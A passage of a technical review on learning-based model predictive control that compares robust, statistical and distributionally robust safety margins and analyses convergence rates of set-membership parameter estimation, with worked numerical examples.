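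Under persistent excitation, the part of the margin due to model error goes to zero. The noise part stays at $\sqrt{2rn/\delta}$, or about 11 times the prior bound on the standard deviation for $n = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$. To reduce it, the controller can fit the model to the first $k_0$ samples and estimate the noise covariance from the rest. A larger $k_0$ gives a better model but a worse covariance estimate.

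The paper contains no simulation, and its guarantee covers one step at a time. Farokhi and colleagues state that recursive feasibility would require uncertainty sets that never grow, planning over feedback rules, and a robust control invariant set.

### Tube MPC with a learned confidence region

Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) combine all three in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*. Besides a known noise bound, they assume that the noise is independent and has zero mean and a known minimum variance. They object that robust adaptive MPC starts from a parameter set that someone has to justify, so they compute this set from data.

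In the offline phase, the controller applies bounded inputs with a random component and collects $k_0$ samples. Regularised least squares then gives an estimate and an error radius, and the parameter set is a box around the estimate. In the online phase, the controller keeps updating the estimate and intersects each new box with the previous set, so the set never grows. Tube MPC uses this set as in the previous section. The tube's cross-sections are shifted and scaled copies of one polytope, which keeps the problem convex.

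The proof of recursive feasibility is also the same as in the previous section. It holds whenever the true model lies in every box, a single event with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because the noise is bounded, the guarantee depends on no other random event, so $\delta$ covers the entire online run rather than one step. The one-step filters lack this property because each new Gaussian disturbance can cause a failure.

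However, the guarantee begins only after the offline phase, which must outlast a burn-in period and has no safety guarantee of its own. The proof requires only that the offline states stay bounded. For unstable systems, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting several short trajectories and resetting the system between them, which is impossible for a drone in flight. They also assume that one feedback rule stabilises every model in the first parameter set.

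Prior knowledge of the model comes back as well, through the error radius:

$$\bar\epsilon_k = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\theta^*\|_F + \text{(a noise term)}}{\sqrt{\tfrac14\,c\,q\,(k-1) + \gamma}} .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the regularisation weight and $\theta^*$ is the true $[A\;B]$. The constants $c$ and $q$ describe the excitation, in that the squared signal in every direction of state and input is at least $c$ with probability at least $q$. To compute the radius, the designer needs an upper bound $s$ on $\|\theta^*\|_F$, which the safety filter also requires.

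The paper's example is an unstable system with two states, an input gain of 0.5, $\gamma = 0.01$ and noise uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1. In the plotted run, the state stays inside the predicted tube and the controller meets every constraint. The example appears to use 200 offline samples, for which the theorem's radius would be very large. When the predicted state is zero, the next state consists of noise alone, so $c\,q$ cannot exceed about 0.0015. The true matrices have $\|\theta^*\|_F \approx 1.7$. At $k = 200$, the first term of the radius is therefore at least 0.58, which already exceeds the input gain, and the noise term adds to it. The simulated controller therefore probably used a smaller radius than the theorem provides, which would mean that the run shows the algorithm working without the theorem's guarantee.

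## Safety margins calculated for the same noise

For the same noise, a worst-case margin can be larger or smaller than a statistical one, depending on the shape of the noise distribution, how many disturbances add up before the limit applies, and how long the guarantee has to last. A disturbance $w$ between $-1$ and 1, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a single upper limit on the state, is enough to show all three effects.

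### One disturbance

As in the first section, the robust margin is 1, and the exact chance-constraint margin is 0.9 if the designer knows that the noise is uniform. If the designer knows only that the mean is zero and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\sigma \approx 4.36\,\sigma .$$

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, tighten a robot's constraints with this formula. Uniform noise on the interval has $\sigma = 0.577$, so the margin is 2.52, more than twice the largest possible disturbance. The formula has to cover every distribution with that variance, including one that takes the value 2.52 with probability 5% and $-0.13$ otherwise, because it doesn't use the noise bound that would rule such a distribution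 out.

The order changes if the noise is nearly Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.2$, cut off at $\pm 1$. The exact margin is 0.33 and the Chebyshev margin 0.87, while the robust margin is still 1. The robust margin depends only on the noise bound, whereas the other two shrink as the noise concentrates near zero. At $\delta = 0.05$, the Chebyshev margin is smaller than the robust one if $\sigma$ is below 0.229. This threshold falls to 0.1 for $\delta = 0.01$ and to 0.03 for $\delta = 0.001$, so knowing only the variance helps little when the permitted risk is small.

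Knowing that the mean is zero doesn't reduce the robust margin. The noise could be $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, and any margin below 1 would then fail half the time.

### Noise that accumulates

Suppose the state starts at zero and follows $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + w(t)$ with $0 < a < 1$. Then

$$x(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} a^i\, w(t-1-i).$$

The error in tube MPC follows an equation of this kind. In the running example, where the growth factor is 1.2, the feedback $u = -0.3x$ gives $a = 0.9$ and the stronger feedback $u = -0.7x$ gives $a = 0.5$.

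In the worst case every disturbance equals 1, so the robust margin approaches $1/(1-a)$. That is 10 for $a = 0.9$ and 2 for $a = 0.5$. If the disturbances are independent and have zero mean, they partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how large their sum is likely to be. Ben-Tal and colleagues state it for any fixed weights $z_i$:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i z_i w_i > \Omega\,\|z\|_2\Big) \le e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

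The proof uses the fact that, for zero-mean noise in $[-1,1]$, the average of $e^{s z_i w_i}$ is at most $e^{s^2 z_i^2/2}$ for every $s$. Because the noise terms are independent, these averages multiply. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the sum exceeds $m$ by $\exp(s^2\|z\|_2^2/2 - sm)$, which is smallest at $s = m/\|z\|_2^2$.

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives $\Omega = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)} \approx 2.45$. With weights $a^i$, the margin approaches $\Omega/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, which is 5.6 for $a = 0.9$ and 2.8 for $a = 0.5$. The long-run margins compare as follows:

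| Method | One disturbance | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Hoeffding | 2.45 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Chebyshev, $\sigma = 0.577$ | 2.52 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Known distribution, uniform | 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Chebyshev, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.87 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Known distribution, near-Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The robust margin is the sum of the weights, while the Hoeffding margin is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. For $n$ equally weighted disturbances, the margins are $n$ and $2.45\sqrt{n}$, so the Hoeffding margin is smaller when $n$ is at least 6. With $a = 0.9$, the robust margin is smaller for the first six steps, and the Hoeffding margin is smaller from the seventh. In the long run, the Hoeffding margin is smaller only if $a$ exceeds 0.71. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that $\Omega = 7.44$ brings the risk below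 $10^{-12}$. Even then, the Hoeffding margin is smaller for 56 or more equally weighted disturbances.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require an estimate of the noise distribution, so its margin, like the robust one, is valid from the first step. However, the noise must be independent across time steps and have zero mean. A steady wind of $w = 1$ stays within the noise bound, but with $a = 0.9$ it would push the state past the Hoeffding margin of 5.6 after eight steps. If the designer knows only that the noise mean lies within $\pm\mu$, the Hoeffding margin grows by $\mu/(1-a)$ and exceeds the robust margin of 10 once $\mu$ is above 0.44.

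The margins in the known-distribution rows are much lower, but they are hard to compute in general. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, finding the violation probability for a linear constraint is NP-hard even for independent uniform disturbances, and simulation needs on the order of $1/\delta$ samples or more. Inequalities such as Hoeffding's avoid this calculation but achieve only part of the possible margin reduction.

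Strong feedback favours the robust margin because such feedback removes old disturbances before they accumulate. With $u = -1.2x$, the running example has $a = 0$, so the table's first column applies at every step.

### Protecting a whole run

A 5% risk at each of 100 independent steps makes at least one violation 99.4% likely. Splitting $\delta$ equally over $N$ steps fixes this but raises the long-run Hoeffding margin to

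$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{1-a^2}} .$$

For $a = 0.9$ this is 8.9 for a run of 100 steps. It exceeds the robust margin when

$$N > \delta\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1+a}{2(1-a)}\Big),$$

which is about 670 steps. From then on, the robust margin is smaller and also guarantees no violations at all. The result is very sensitive to $a$, and for $a = 0.95$ the crossover comes only after about 15 million steps.

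Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, avoid splitting the risk by using Freedman's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random process crosses a threshold at any time during the run. The inequality requires a limit on each step's unpredictable change and on its variance. In their test system, $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) + w(t)$ with $|w| \le 1$, the worst-case deviation approaches 100. In simulations of up to 400 steps with three noise distributions of variance at most 1/3, the observed failure rates stay below their bound.

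This gives a smaller margin than splitting for short runs but a larger one for long runs. For a 20-step run starting from zero with $\delta = 0.05$, their formula gives a margin of 8.2, compared with 14.1 for Hoeffding with a split and 18.2 for the worst case. For 100 steps, the figures are 28, 26 and 63. The bound weakens as the run gets longer because their proof scales the threshold by $0.99^N$. At 400 steps, the bound on the risk is still 91% at the largest deviation the noise can cause, while Hoeffding with a split gives a margin of 30.

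### Using the smaller margin

The controller doesn't have to commit to one kind of margin in advance. Let $m_R$ be the robust margin and $m_S$ a statistical one with $\Pr(w > m_S) \le \delta$. If the controller uses $m = \min(m_R, m_S)$, a violation requires $w > m_R$ or $w > m_S$, so

$$\Pr(w > m) \le \Pr(w > m_R) + \Pr(w > m_S) \le 0 + \delta .$$

The first probability is zero because the noise bound is valid. The argument still holds if $m_S$ depends on past data and the controller picks the smaller margin after computing both. If both margins were statistical and computed from data, the same sum would give $2\delta$ instead of $\delta$. Cosner and colleagues include a version of the rule for whole runs by setting their risk bound to zero for any deviation beyond the worst case.

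For accumulated noise, Ben-Tal and colleagues give a better combination. They divide each weight $z_i$ into two parts, $p_i + q_i$, and use the margin

$$\min_{p+q=z}\; \|p\|_1 + \Omega\,\|q\|_2 .$$

The first term covers the worst case for the $p$ part, and the second covers the $q$ part with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $q = 0$ gives the robust margin and setting $p = 0$ gives Hoeffding's, so the best division never gives a larger margin than either. For $a = 0.7$, the robust margin is 3.33, Hoeffding's is 3.43 and the combined margin is 3.01. Most of the improvement occurs where the two margins are close, and for $a = 0.9$ it is negligible.

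This margin equals the robust margin for the part of the box that lies inside a ball of radius $\Omega$. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the constraint holds with the stated probability even when this set contains none of the disturbances that could occur, because the constraint depends on their weighted sum. For example, if each disturbance is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability and there are more than $\Omega^2$ of them, every possible combination lies outside the ball.

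### Uncertainty budgets

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed an adjustable alternative in 2004. Their uncertainty budget $\gamma$ limits the total size of the disturbances, relative to their individual bounds:

$$|w_i| \le 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{L} |w_i| \le \gamma .$$

When the budget $\gamma$ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the $\gamma$ largest weights, as if the disturbances with those weights took their worst values and the others were zero. The designer can set the level of caution by choosing $\gamma$ between 0, which ignores the noise, and $L$, which gives the robust margin.

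Without a probability model, the constraint is guaranteed to hold only if the disturbances stay within the budget. For independent, zero-mean disturbances, Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that the risk of violating it is at most $e^{-\gamma^2/(2L)}$. Limiting this bound to 5% requires a budget of $\gamma = 2.45\sqrt{L}$, which is 24.5 for 100 disturbances. If all weights are 1, the margin is 24.5, the same as Hoeffding's, compared with a robust margin of 100. With weights $0.9^i$, it is 9.2, close to the robust margin of 10, because the 24 most recent disturbances have most of the total weight.

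The budget is computationally easier than Hoeffding's margin because it keeps linear problems linear. This matters when the controller optimises its feedback rule online, because the weights then depend on the decision. If the feedback is fixed, the designer can calculate either margin in advance.

Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the methods on a portfolio of 200 assets with independent returns in known ranges. The robust solution keeps all the money in the bank, where it is certain to earn 5%. With a permitted risk of 0.5%, the budget guarantees a profit of 10.1% and the combined box-and-ball set 12.0%. Both solutions are still conservative. In a simulation where every return took one of its two extreme values, the actual risk was about 50 times smaller than permitted for the budget and 10 times smaller for the combined set.

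### Families of distributions

A distributionally robust constraint lies between an exact chance constraint and a robust one, and its conservatism depends on how large a family of distributions it covers. The Chebyshev margin is exact for the family with a given mean and variance. If the family also has to respect the noise bound, the exact margin becomes

$$\min(1,\ 4.36\,\sigma).$$

The margin can't be smaller than 1 when $\sigma > 0.229$, because a distribution with the required mean and variance can then put slightly more than 5% of its probability at $w = 1$, and any smaller margin would fail too often. Uniform noise has $\sigma$ above this threshold, so knowing its exact variance doesn't reduce the margin for a one-step constraint.

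In practice, the mean and variance are uncertain too. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, consider all distributions whose mean and covariance lie within a distance $\rho$ of nominal values. For scalar noise this distance is $\sqrt{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2 + (\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2}$, and the one-step margin with $\hat\mu = 0$ is

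$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\hat\sigma + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta}} .$$

In the long run, the first term grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, like the Hoeffding margin, but the second grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$, because an error in the mean pushes in the same direction at every step. With $a = 0.9$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.2$, a radius of 0.1 raises the long-run margin from 2.0 to 6.5, above Hoeffding's 5.6. With a radius above 0.18, the margin exceeds even the robust margin. This can happen because the family includes distributions with unbounded support, so the formula does not cap the margin at the robust one.

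Another kind of family is the Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\theta$ of the observed samples. This distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, and *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes $\theta$ as a budget for that transport. According to *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2020), the main advantage over moment sets is that $\theta$ can shrink as data accumulate, until only the true distribution remains. For uniform noise the margin would therefore approach 0.9, whereas the Chebyshev margin stays at 2.52 however much data the controller has.

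The margin follows from asking how far the budget reaches. To make a limit fail, an adversary must move 5% of the probability beyond it, and the cheapest way is to move the largest samples. If $\bar w_\delta$ is the average of the largest 5% of samples, moving them to $m$ costs $\delta(m - \bar w_\delta)$. When this point lies beyond all the samples and the ball respects the noise bound, the margin is

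$$\min\Big(1,\ \bar w_\delta + \frac{\theta}{\delta}\Big).$$

Dividing by $\delta = 0.05$ multiplies the radius by 20. Once $\theta$ reaches $2\delta = 0.1$, the budget is enough to move 5% of the probability from one end of the interval to the other, and the constraint is exactly the robust one regardless of the samples. With no samples at all, the family contains every distribution on the interval, and the constraint is again the robust one.

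The number of samples needed to leave this regime depends on the formula for $\theta$. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a paper on power grids, discusses the choice

$$\theta = D\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}},$$

where $D$ is the width of the interval, $N$ the number of samples and $\beta$ the confidence that the ball contains the true distribution. For $D = 2$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the constraint is always robust up to about 2,400 samples. For typical samples of the near-Gaussian noise it stays robust until about 28,000, and for uniform noise until nearly four million. The paper likewise found this radius too conservative to gain a noticeable advantage over ordinary robust optimisation with a reasonable amount of data, and looked for a tighter one.

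By comparison, the largest of 59 samples gives a valid margin with the same 95% confidence. The Wasserstein ball needs far more data because it has to contain the whole distribution, while a single limit depends only on the upper tail.

Some methods ignore the known support to simplify the optimisation. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) warns that this may require many more samples, and recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation to reduce the extra conservatism. In the scalar example, the term $\theta/\delta$ alone would be 9.8 after 100 samples, although the noise never exceeds 1. Cross-validation can give a much smaller radius, but the formula's guarantee no longer applies to it.

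*Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) keeps the noise bound by using a Wasserstein ball of distributions on a known bounded set. Its controller optimises how later inputs respond to earlier disturbances. To keep the problem convex, it constrains the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst $\delta$ share of outcomes. This is slightly stricter than a chance constraint. For known uniform noise, it gives a margin of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the chance constraint.

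*Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) applies Wasserstein margins to a system whose dynamics are unknown at the start. The controller fits a neural network to the data and calculates the margin from the network's prediction errors, so the margin starts large and shrinks as the model improves. The controller can't calculate a margin before the first step, so the designer has to supply one input known to be safe. The statistical argument looks weak in the early steps, because the errors of a model that keeps changing are not independent samples from one distribution.

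### Why feasibility needs a separate proof

A margin that keeps the one-step risk at $\delta$ does not ensure that a permitted input will satisfy the constraint at the next step. In the running example with uniform noise, the exact chance constraint requires $|1.2x + u| \le 11.1$. At $x = 11.75$, full braking brings the predicted next state to exactly 11.1, so the constraint holds and the risk of exceeding 12 is 5%. But the next state exceeds 11.75 with probability 17.5%, and from there no permitted input satisfies the constraint.

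The same problem affects plans over several steps. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) explains that the risk of violation changes once the controller measures a disturbance. A plan made at time $t$ may accept a 5% risk at $t+3$. After an unlucky first disturbance, that risk may be 30%, so the rest of the plan is no longer permitted. A robust plan avoids this because it already covers every disturbance.

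One remedy treats only the last disturbance statistically and all earlier ones as worst cases. This keeps the plan feasible whichever disturbances occur, but loses most of the statistical advantage. With $a = 0.9$ and uniform noise, the long-run margin is $9 + 0.9 = 9.9$, compared with 10 for the robust method and 2.2 for the method that uses the known distribution. With the near-Gaussian noise, it is still 9.3. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) likewise uses a Wasserstein margin for the chance constraint and adds a worst-case margin for recursive feasibility.

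Lorenzen and colleagues restrict only the first step in this way. They compute a robust control invariant set of states from which the chance-constrained problem has a solution, and require the next state to lie in it for every disturbance. The remaining steps can use the smaller statistical margins. The shifted old plan may become infeasible, but another feasible plan always exists. A parameter caps the probability that the old plan becomes infeasible. Raising it enlarges the set of feasible states but weakens the guarantees on average cost and speed of convergence.

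With this robust first step, permitting some risk of violation has no benefit in the running example. The largest invariant set is still $|x| \le 10$, and a state that stays there never reaches the limit of 12. Permitting violations helps only if the system can recover from them. If the limit were 5, the input would be strong enough to recover from a small violation, and the chance constraint would allow predictions up to 4.1 for uniform noise, or 4.67 for the near-Gaussian noise, instead of 4.

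Both remedies need a noise bound. Without one, controllers typically switch to a backup solution when the optimisation problem becomes infeasible, according to *A stochastic output-feedback MPC scheme for distributed systems* (2020). Sun and colleagues avoid this infeasibility by never resetting the nominal state to the measured one. The nominal state evolves without noise, so the shifted plan always remains feasible, and the measurement affects only the cost function.

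Their guarantee then applies to the risk calculated at the start of the run, not the risk given the latest measurement. Suppose $a = 0.9$, the nominal state is at its tightened limit, and uniform noise has already used up a margin of 5.6. If the nominal state remains there, the risk at the next step is 22%, although the risk calculated at the start was at most 5%.

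## How fast worst-case parameter sets shrink

A controller that starts with a wide range of possible models has to be cautious, but it can drop most of that caution within a few hundred steps. As already shown, a valid noise bound guarantees that the set contains the true parameter, but how fast the set shrinks is a matter of probability, because it depends on how often the noise comes close to its bound and how well the data excite the system. An adversary who chooses the disturbances can stop the learning, as in the earlier example with $w = (1-a)x$.

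### Why noise near the bound is informative

Take the scalar system $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$ with $|w| \le 1$ again, and suppose the controller makes every observation at $x = 5$. A candidate $\hat a$ survives an observation if the disturbance it implies, $w - 5(\hat a - a)$, lies between $-1$ and 1. This means

$$-\frac{1-w}{5} \;\le\; \hat a - a \;\le\; \frac{1+w}{5}.$$

A disturbance of zero leaves candidates up to 0.2 on either side of the true value. A disturbance of 0.95 rules out every candidate more than 0.01 below the true value, but leaves candidates up to 0.39 above it. Disturbances near $-1$ instead rule out all but the closest candidates above the true value. After $T$ observations, the width of the set depends only on the largest and smallest disturbances. It is one fifth of the sum of the largest disturbance's distance from $1$ and the smallest disturbance's distance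 from $-1$.

With uniform noise, the largest of $T$ disturbances is on average $2/(T+1)$ below 1, so the average width is $4/(5(T+1))$. Least squares averages the noise out, so its error is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The table compares the average width of the set, ignoring the prior range, with that of an approximate 95% least-squares interval that uses the exact noise variance. The near-Gaussian noise is the same as earlier, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and a cut-off at $\pm 1$.

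| Observations | Set, uniform noise | Least squares, uniform noise | Set, near-Gaussian noise | Least squares, near-Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.0079 | 0.045 | 0.199 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.141 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0045 | 0.092 | 0.0016 |

Under uniform noise, 100 observations reduce the safety margin at $x = 5$ from 2 to about 1.02, and nearly all of the remaining margin covers the noise itself. Under near-Gaussian noise, the set is much wider than the least-squares interval, because a disturbance within 10% of the upper bound occurs only about three times in a million steps. The set's width also eventually falls like $1/T$, but only after a million observations or more. The narrower least-squares interval cannot replace the set in a worst-case proof, because it misses the true value about 5% of the time.

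### The convergence theorem

In a control system each disturbance affects the next state, so the data depend on past noise. Lu and colleagues proved that the parameter set converges in this setting, but gave no rate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, proved the first rate. Write the system as $x(t+1) = \theta^* z(t) + w(t)$, where $z$ contains the $n$ states and all the inputs, $p$ numbers in total, and $\theta^* = [A\;B]$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

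1. The disturbances are independent and identically distributed, with zero mean and some variance in every direction. Each component stays within $\pm\bar w$.
2. The vector $z$ stays bounded. In addition, for every direction $\lambda$ of length 1 and whatever has happened so far, $|\lambda \cdot z(t+1)|$ is at least $\sigma_z$ with probability at least $p_z$. This is a statistical form of persistent excitation.
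3. The noise bound is tight. For every $\epsilon > 0$, each component of the noise comes within $\epsilon$ of $\bar w$ with probability at least $q(\epsilon) > 0$, and likewise within $\epsilon$ of $-\bar w$.

A robust MPC controller can satisfy the second assumption by adding bounded random excitation, as Dean and colleagues do. The diameter of the set $\Theta_T$ is the largest distance between two of its members. For any threshold $D$ and any block length $m < T$, the theorem states that

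$$\Pr(\operatorname{diam}\Theta_T > D) \;\le\; \frac{T}{m}\,C_1\,e^{-p_z^2 m/8} \;+\; C_2\left(1 - q\!\left(\frac{\sigma_z p_z D}{16\sqrt n}\right)\right)^{T/m}.$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $T$ or $D$, but they grow exponentially with $p$ and $np$, respectively. The first term bounds the probability that the data fail to excite the system, and the second bounds the probability that the set is still large even when they do excite it.

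For uniform noise $q(\epsilon) = \epsilon/(2\bar w)$, and for a truncated Gaussian $q(\epsilon)$ is also proportional to $\epsilon$. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the diameter is then at most of order

$$\frac{n^{1.5}\,p^2}{T}.$$

### How the proof works

Let $\gamma$ be the error of a candidate, so that $\hat\theta = \theta^* + \gamma$. The candidate survives step $t$ only if every component of $w(t) - \gamma z(t)$ lies within the noise bound. If the set of surviving candidates has a diameter greater than $D$, at least one of them has an error of at least $D/2$.

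The proof divides the run into blocks of $m$ steps. If the data excite the system, each block contains a step at which $\gamma z(t)$ has a component of at least $\sigma_z p_z D/(16\sqrt n)$. A disturbance at that step eliminates the candidate if it is closer than this to its bound on one particular side. The candidate therefore survives each block with probability at most $1-q$, and all $T/m$ blocks with probability at most $(1-q)^{T/m}$.

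This argument covers one direction of error, but there are infinitely many. Li and colleagues choose finitely many directions such that every other direction is close to one of them, and add up the probabilities. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, $np$, which is where $C_2$ comes from.

The harder problem is that the informative steps depend on the data. Picking them with hindsight might change the distribution of the disturbances at those steps. The proof therefore uses the first step in each block at which the chosen direction of error has a large enough effect on the state. Whether a step qualifies depends only on $z(t)$, which is known before $w(t)$ occurs, so $w(t)$ is still independent of the choice.

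The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. In the scalar example with uniform noise and every observation at $x = 5$, the theorem guarantees a width below 0.4 with 95% confidence only after about 36,000 observations, although a single observation already gives a width of 0.4. These large constants don't make the controller more cautious, because it calculates the set directly from the data without using the theorem. With confidence regions, by contrast, a loose constant in the theorem makes the region itself larger.

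### Why the rate can beat least squares

The error bound for least squares is of order $\sqrt{p/T}$. Quadrupling the data halves this bound but divides the set-membership bound by about four. Li and colleagues also apply their result to the robust design method of Dean and colleagues. When that method uses a set-membership model set, the controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction that shrinks like $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors.

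Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear systems without inputs under Gaussian noise, no estimator can improve on an error of order $\sqrt{n/T}$. The faster rate doesn't contradict this, because it requires bounded noise whose density stays above zero up to the bound. Suppose a candidate's predicted state differs from the true model's by a small amount $s$. Under uniform noise, each observation rules the candidate out with probability proportional to $s$, so about $1/s$ observations are enough. Gaussian noise makes no outcome impossible, so the same difference only makes the data slightly more or less likely, and telling the candidate from the true model takes about $1/s^2$ observations.

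Set-membership estimation with a finite noise bound fails under Gaussian noise because a disturbance larger than the bound can exclude the true parameter from the set. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) adapts the method to unbounded random noise and proves that the set shrinks at a rate of at least order $1/\sqrt T$. This proven rate is slower than the one known for bounded noise.

The theorem's bound grows faster with dimension than the least-squares bound. For a system with $n$ states and no inputs, the set-membership bound grows like $n^{3.5}$, so going from 5 to 25 states multiplies it by about 280, compared with 2.2 for the least-squares bound. Li and colleagues simulated random stable systems of these sizes for 1,000 steps and found that the set's diameter did not grow much faster with dimension than that of the least-squares region. They conclude that the poor scaling probably comes from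 the proof.

### The Boeing 747 and tracking simulations

The main simulation by Li and colleagues uses a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion with four states and two inputs, so the controller has 24 parameters to learn. The inputs are random, and the disturbances follow either a uniform distribution between $-2$ and 2 or a standard Gaussian truncated to that range. The baseline is a 90% least-squares confidence region, computed using the smaller of two published bounds. One of these bounds uses the true magnitude of the parameter matrix, which a designer would not normally know.

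The parameter set was smaller than the baseline's and shrank faster over ten random noise sequences for each distribution, partly because the baseline uses loose constants. The noise also suits the method. Even the truncated Gaussian comes within 10% of its upper bound in about 1.4% of steps, which is thousands of times more often than the near-Gaussian noise in the table above.

The second test measures the effect on control. The system is $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.9u(t) + w(t)$, with uniform noise between $-0.1$ and 0.1 and limits of $\pm 10$ on the state and input. The controller starts with only the bounds 1 to 1.2 on the first coefficient and 0.9 to 1.1 on the second. Tube MPC with a five-step horizon is used to track the target $8\sin(t/20)$, and random inputs of at most 0.01 provide extra excitation.

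To hold the state at 8, the controller applies an input of about $-1.8$. At that point, the initial uncertainty about the coefficients spreads the possible next states over a range of almost 2, about ten times the range due to noise. Learning the model therefore matters much more here than knowing the noise distribution. Tracking soon matched that of a controller with the exact model with set-membership estimation, but took longer with the least-squares region. Li and colleagues had even shrunk that region below its theoretical size to make the trajectories easier to compare. They don't report how close the state came to its limits.

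### When the noise bound is too large

The Boeing simulation also includes noise bounds 2, 3, 5 and 10 times too large. Such a bound is still valid, so the set keeps the true parameter, but the noise no longer comes close to it and the set stops shrinking before it reaches a single point. Li and colleagues prove that, if the designer uses $\hat w \ge \bar w$,

$$\Pr\!\left(\operatorname{diam}\hat\Theta_T > D + \frac{16\sqrt n}{\sigma_z p_z}\,(\hat w - \bar w)\right)$$

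is at most the right-hand side of the original theorem. The proof is almost the same, except that a candidate's effect on the state must now be larger by the excess $\hat w - \bar w$ before a disturbance near $\bar w$ can eliminate it. The remaining error is thus at most proportional to the excess. In the Boeing simulation the excess is 2, 4, 8 and 18, so the limiting term is nine times as large for the loosest bound as for the one that is twice too large.

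In the scalar example, where the true noise bound is 1 and the assumed bound is $\hat w$, the width approaches $2(\hat w - 1)/5$. If $a = 1$ and the assumed bound is 2, no observation at $x = 5$ ever rules out a value in the initial range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the assumed bound is only 10% too large, a width of 0.04 remains. Under uniform noise, the least-squares interval becomes narrower than the set computed with this 10% error after about 85 observations, but it never becomes narrower than the set computed with the exact bound. The faster rate therefore helps only if the designer knows the noise bound accurately or can learn it from data.

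### Other noise shapes and nonlinear systems

The theorem assumes the same bound for every component of the noise, but some components may be larger than others. In a power grid, for example, renewable generation varies more at some sites. Enclosing such noise in a cube would give a loose bound, and the parameter set might not converge to the true parameter. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the result to any convex, closed and bounded noise set.

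The first theorem requires the noise to come close to every point on the boundary of the set that bounds it. For uniform noise in $n$ dimensions, the probability of coming within $\epsilon$ of a corner is of order $\epsilon^n$. The parameter set therefore shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/n}$, slower than least squares for $n > 2$.

The second theorem replaces these small neighbourhoods with thin slices along selected parts of the boundary. For uniform or truncated Gaussian noise on a polytope, a slice of thickness $\epsilon$ along each face has probability of order $\epsilon$, so the rate is again $1/T$. The bound also contains a factor $1/\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the chosen faces cover all directions; for a cube, $\xi = 1/\sqrt n$.

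A ball has no flat faces, so a slice of thickness $\epsilon$ has probability of order only $\epsilon^{(n+1)/2}$, and the proven rate is $T^{-2/(n+1)}$. That equals the least-squares rate for three states and is slower for more. But in simulations of the Boeing model, the set shrank almost as fast for noise in a ball as for noise in a polytope, and Xu and Li expect the bound can be improved. The shift argument above supports this. When a ball or a cube moves a small distance, the share of its volume that ends up outside its old position is proportional to that distance, so the true rate for a ball may also be close to $1/T$.

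They also tested how learning changes when the noise rarely comes near the boundary of its set. For truncated Gaussian noise with the same covariance, they increased the set's radius from 1 to 2 and then 3, giving the estimator the exact set each time, and the parameter sets became larger. The noise bound was tight in all three cases, so a tight bound is not enough for fast learning if the noise seldom comes near it.

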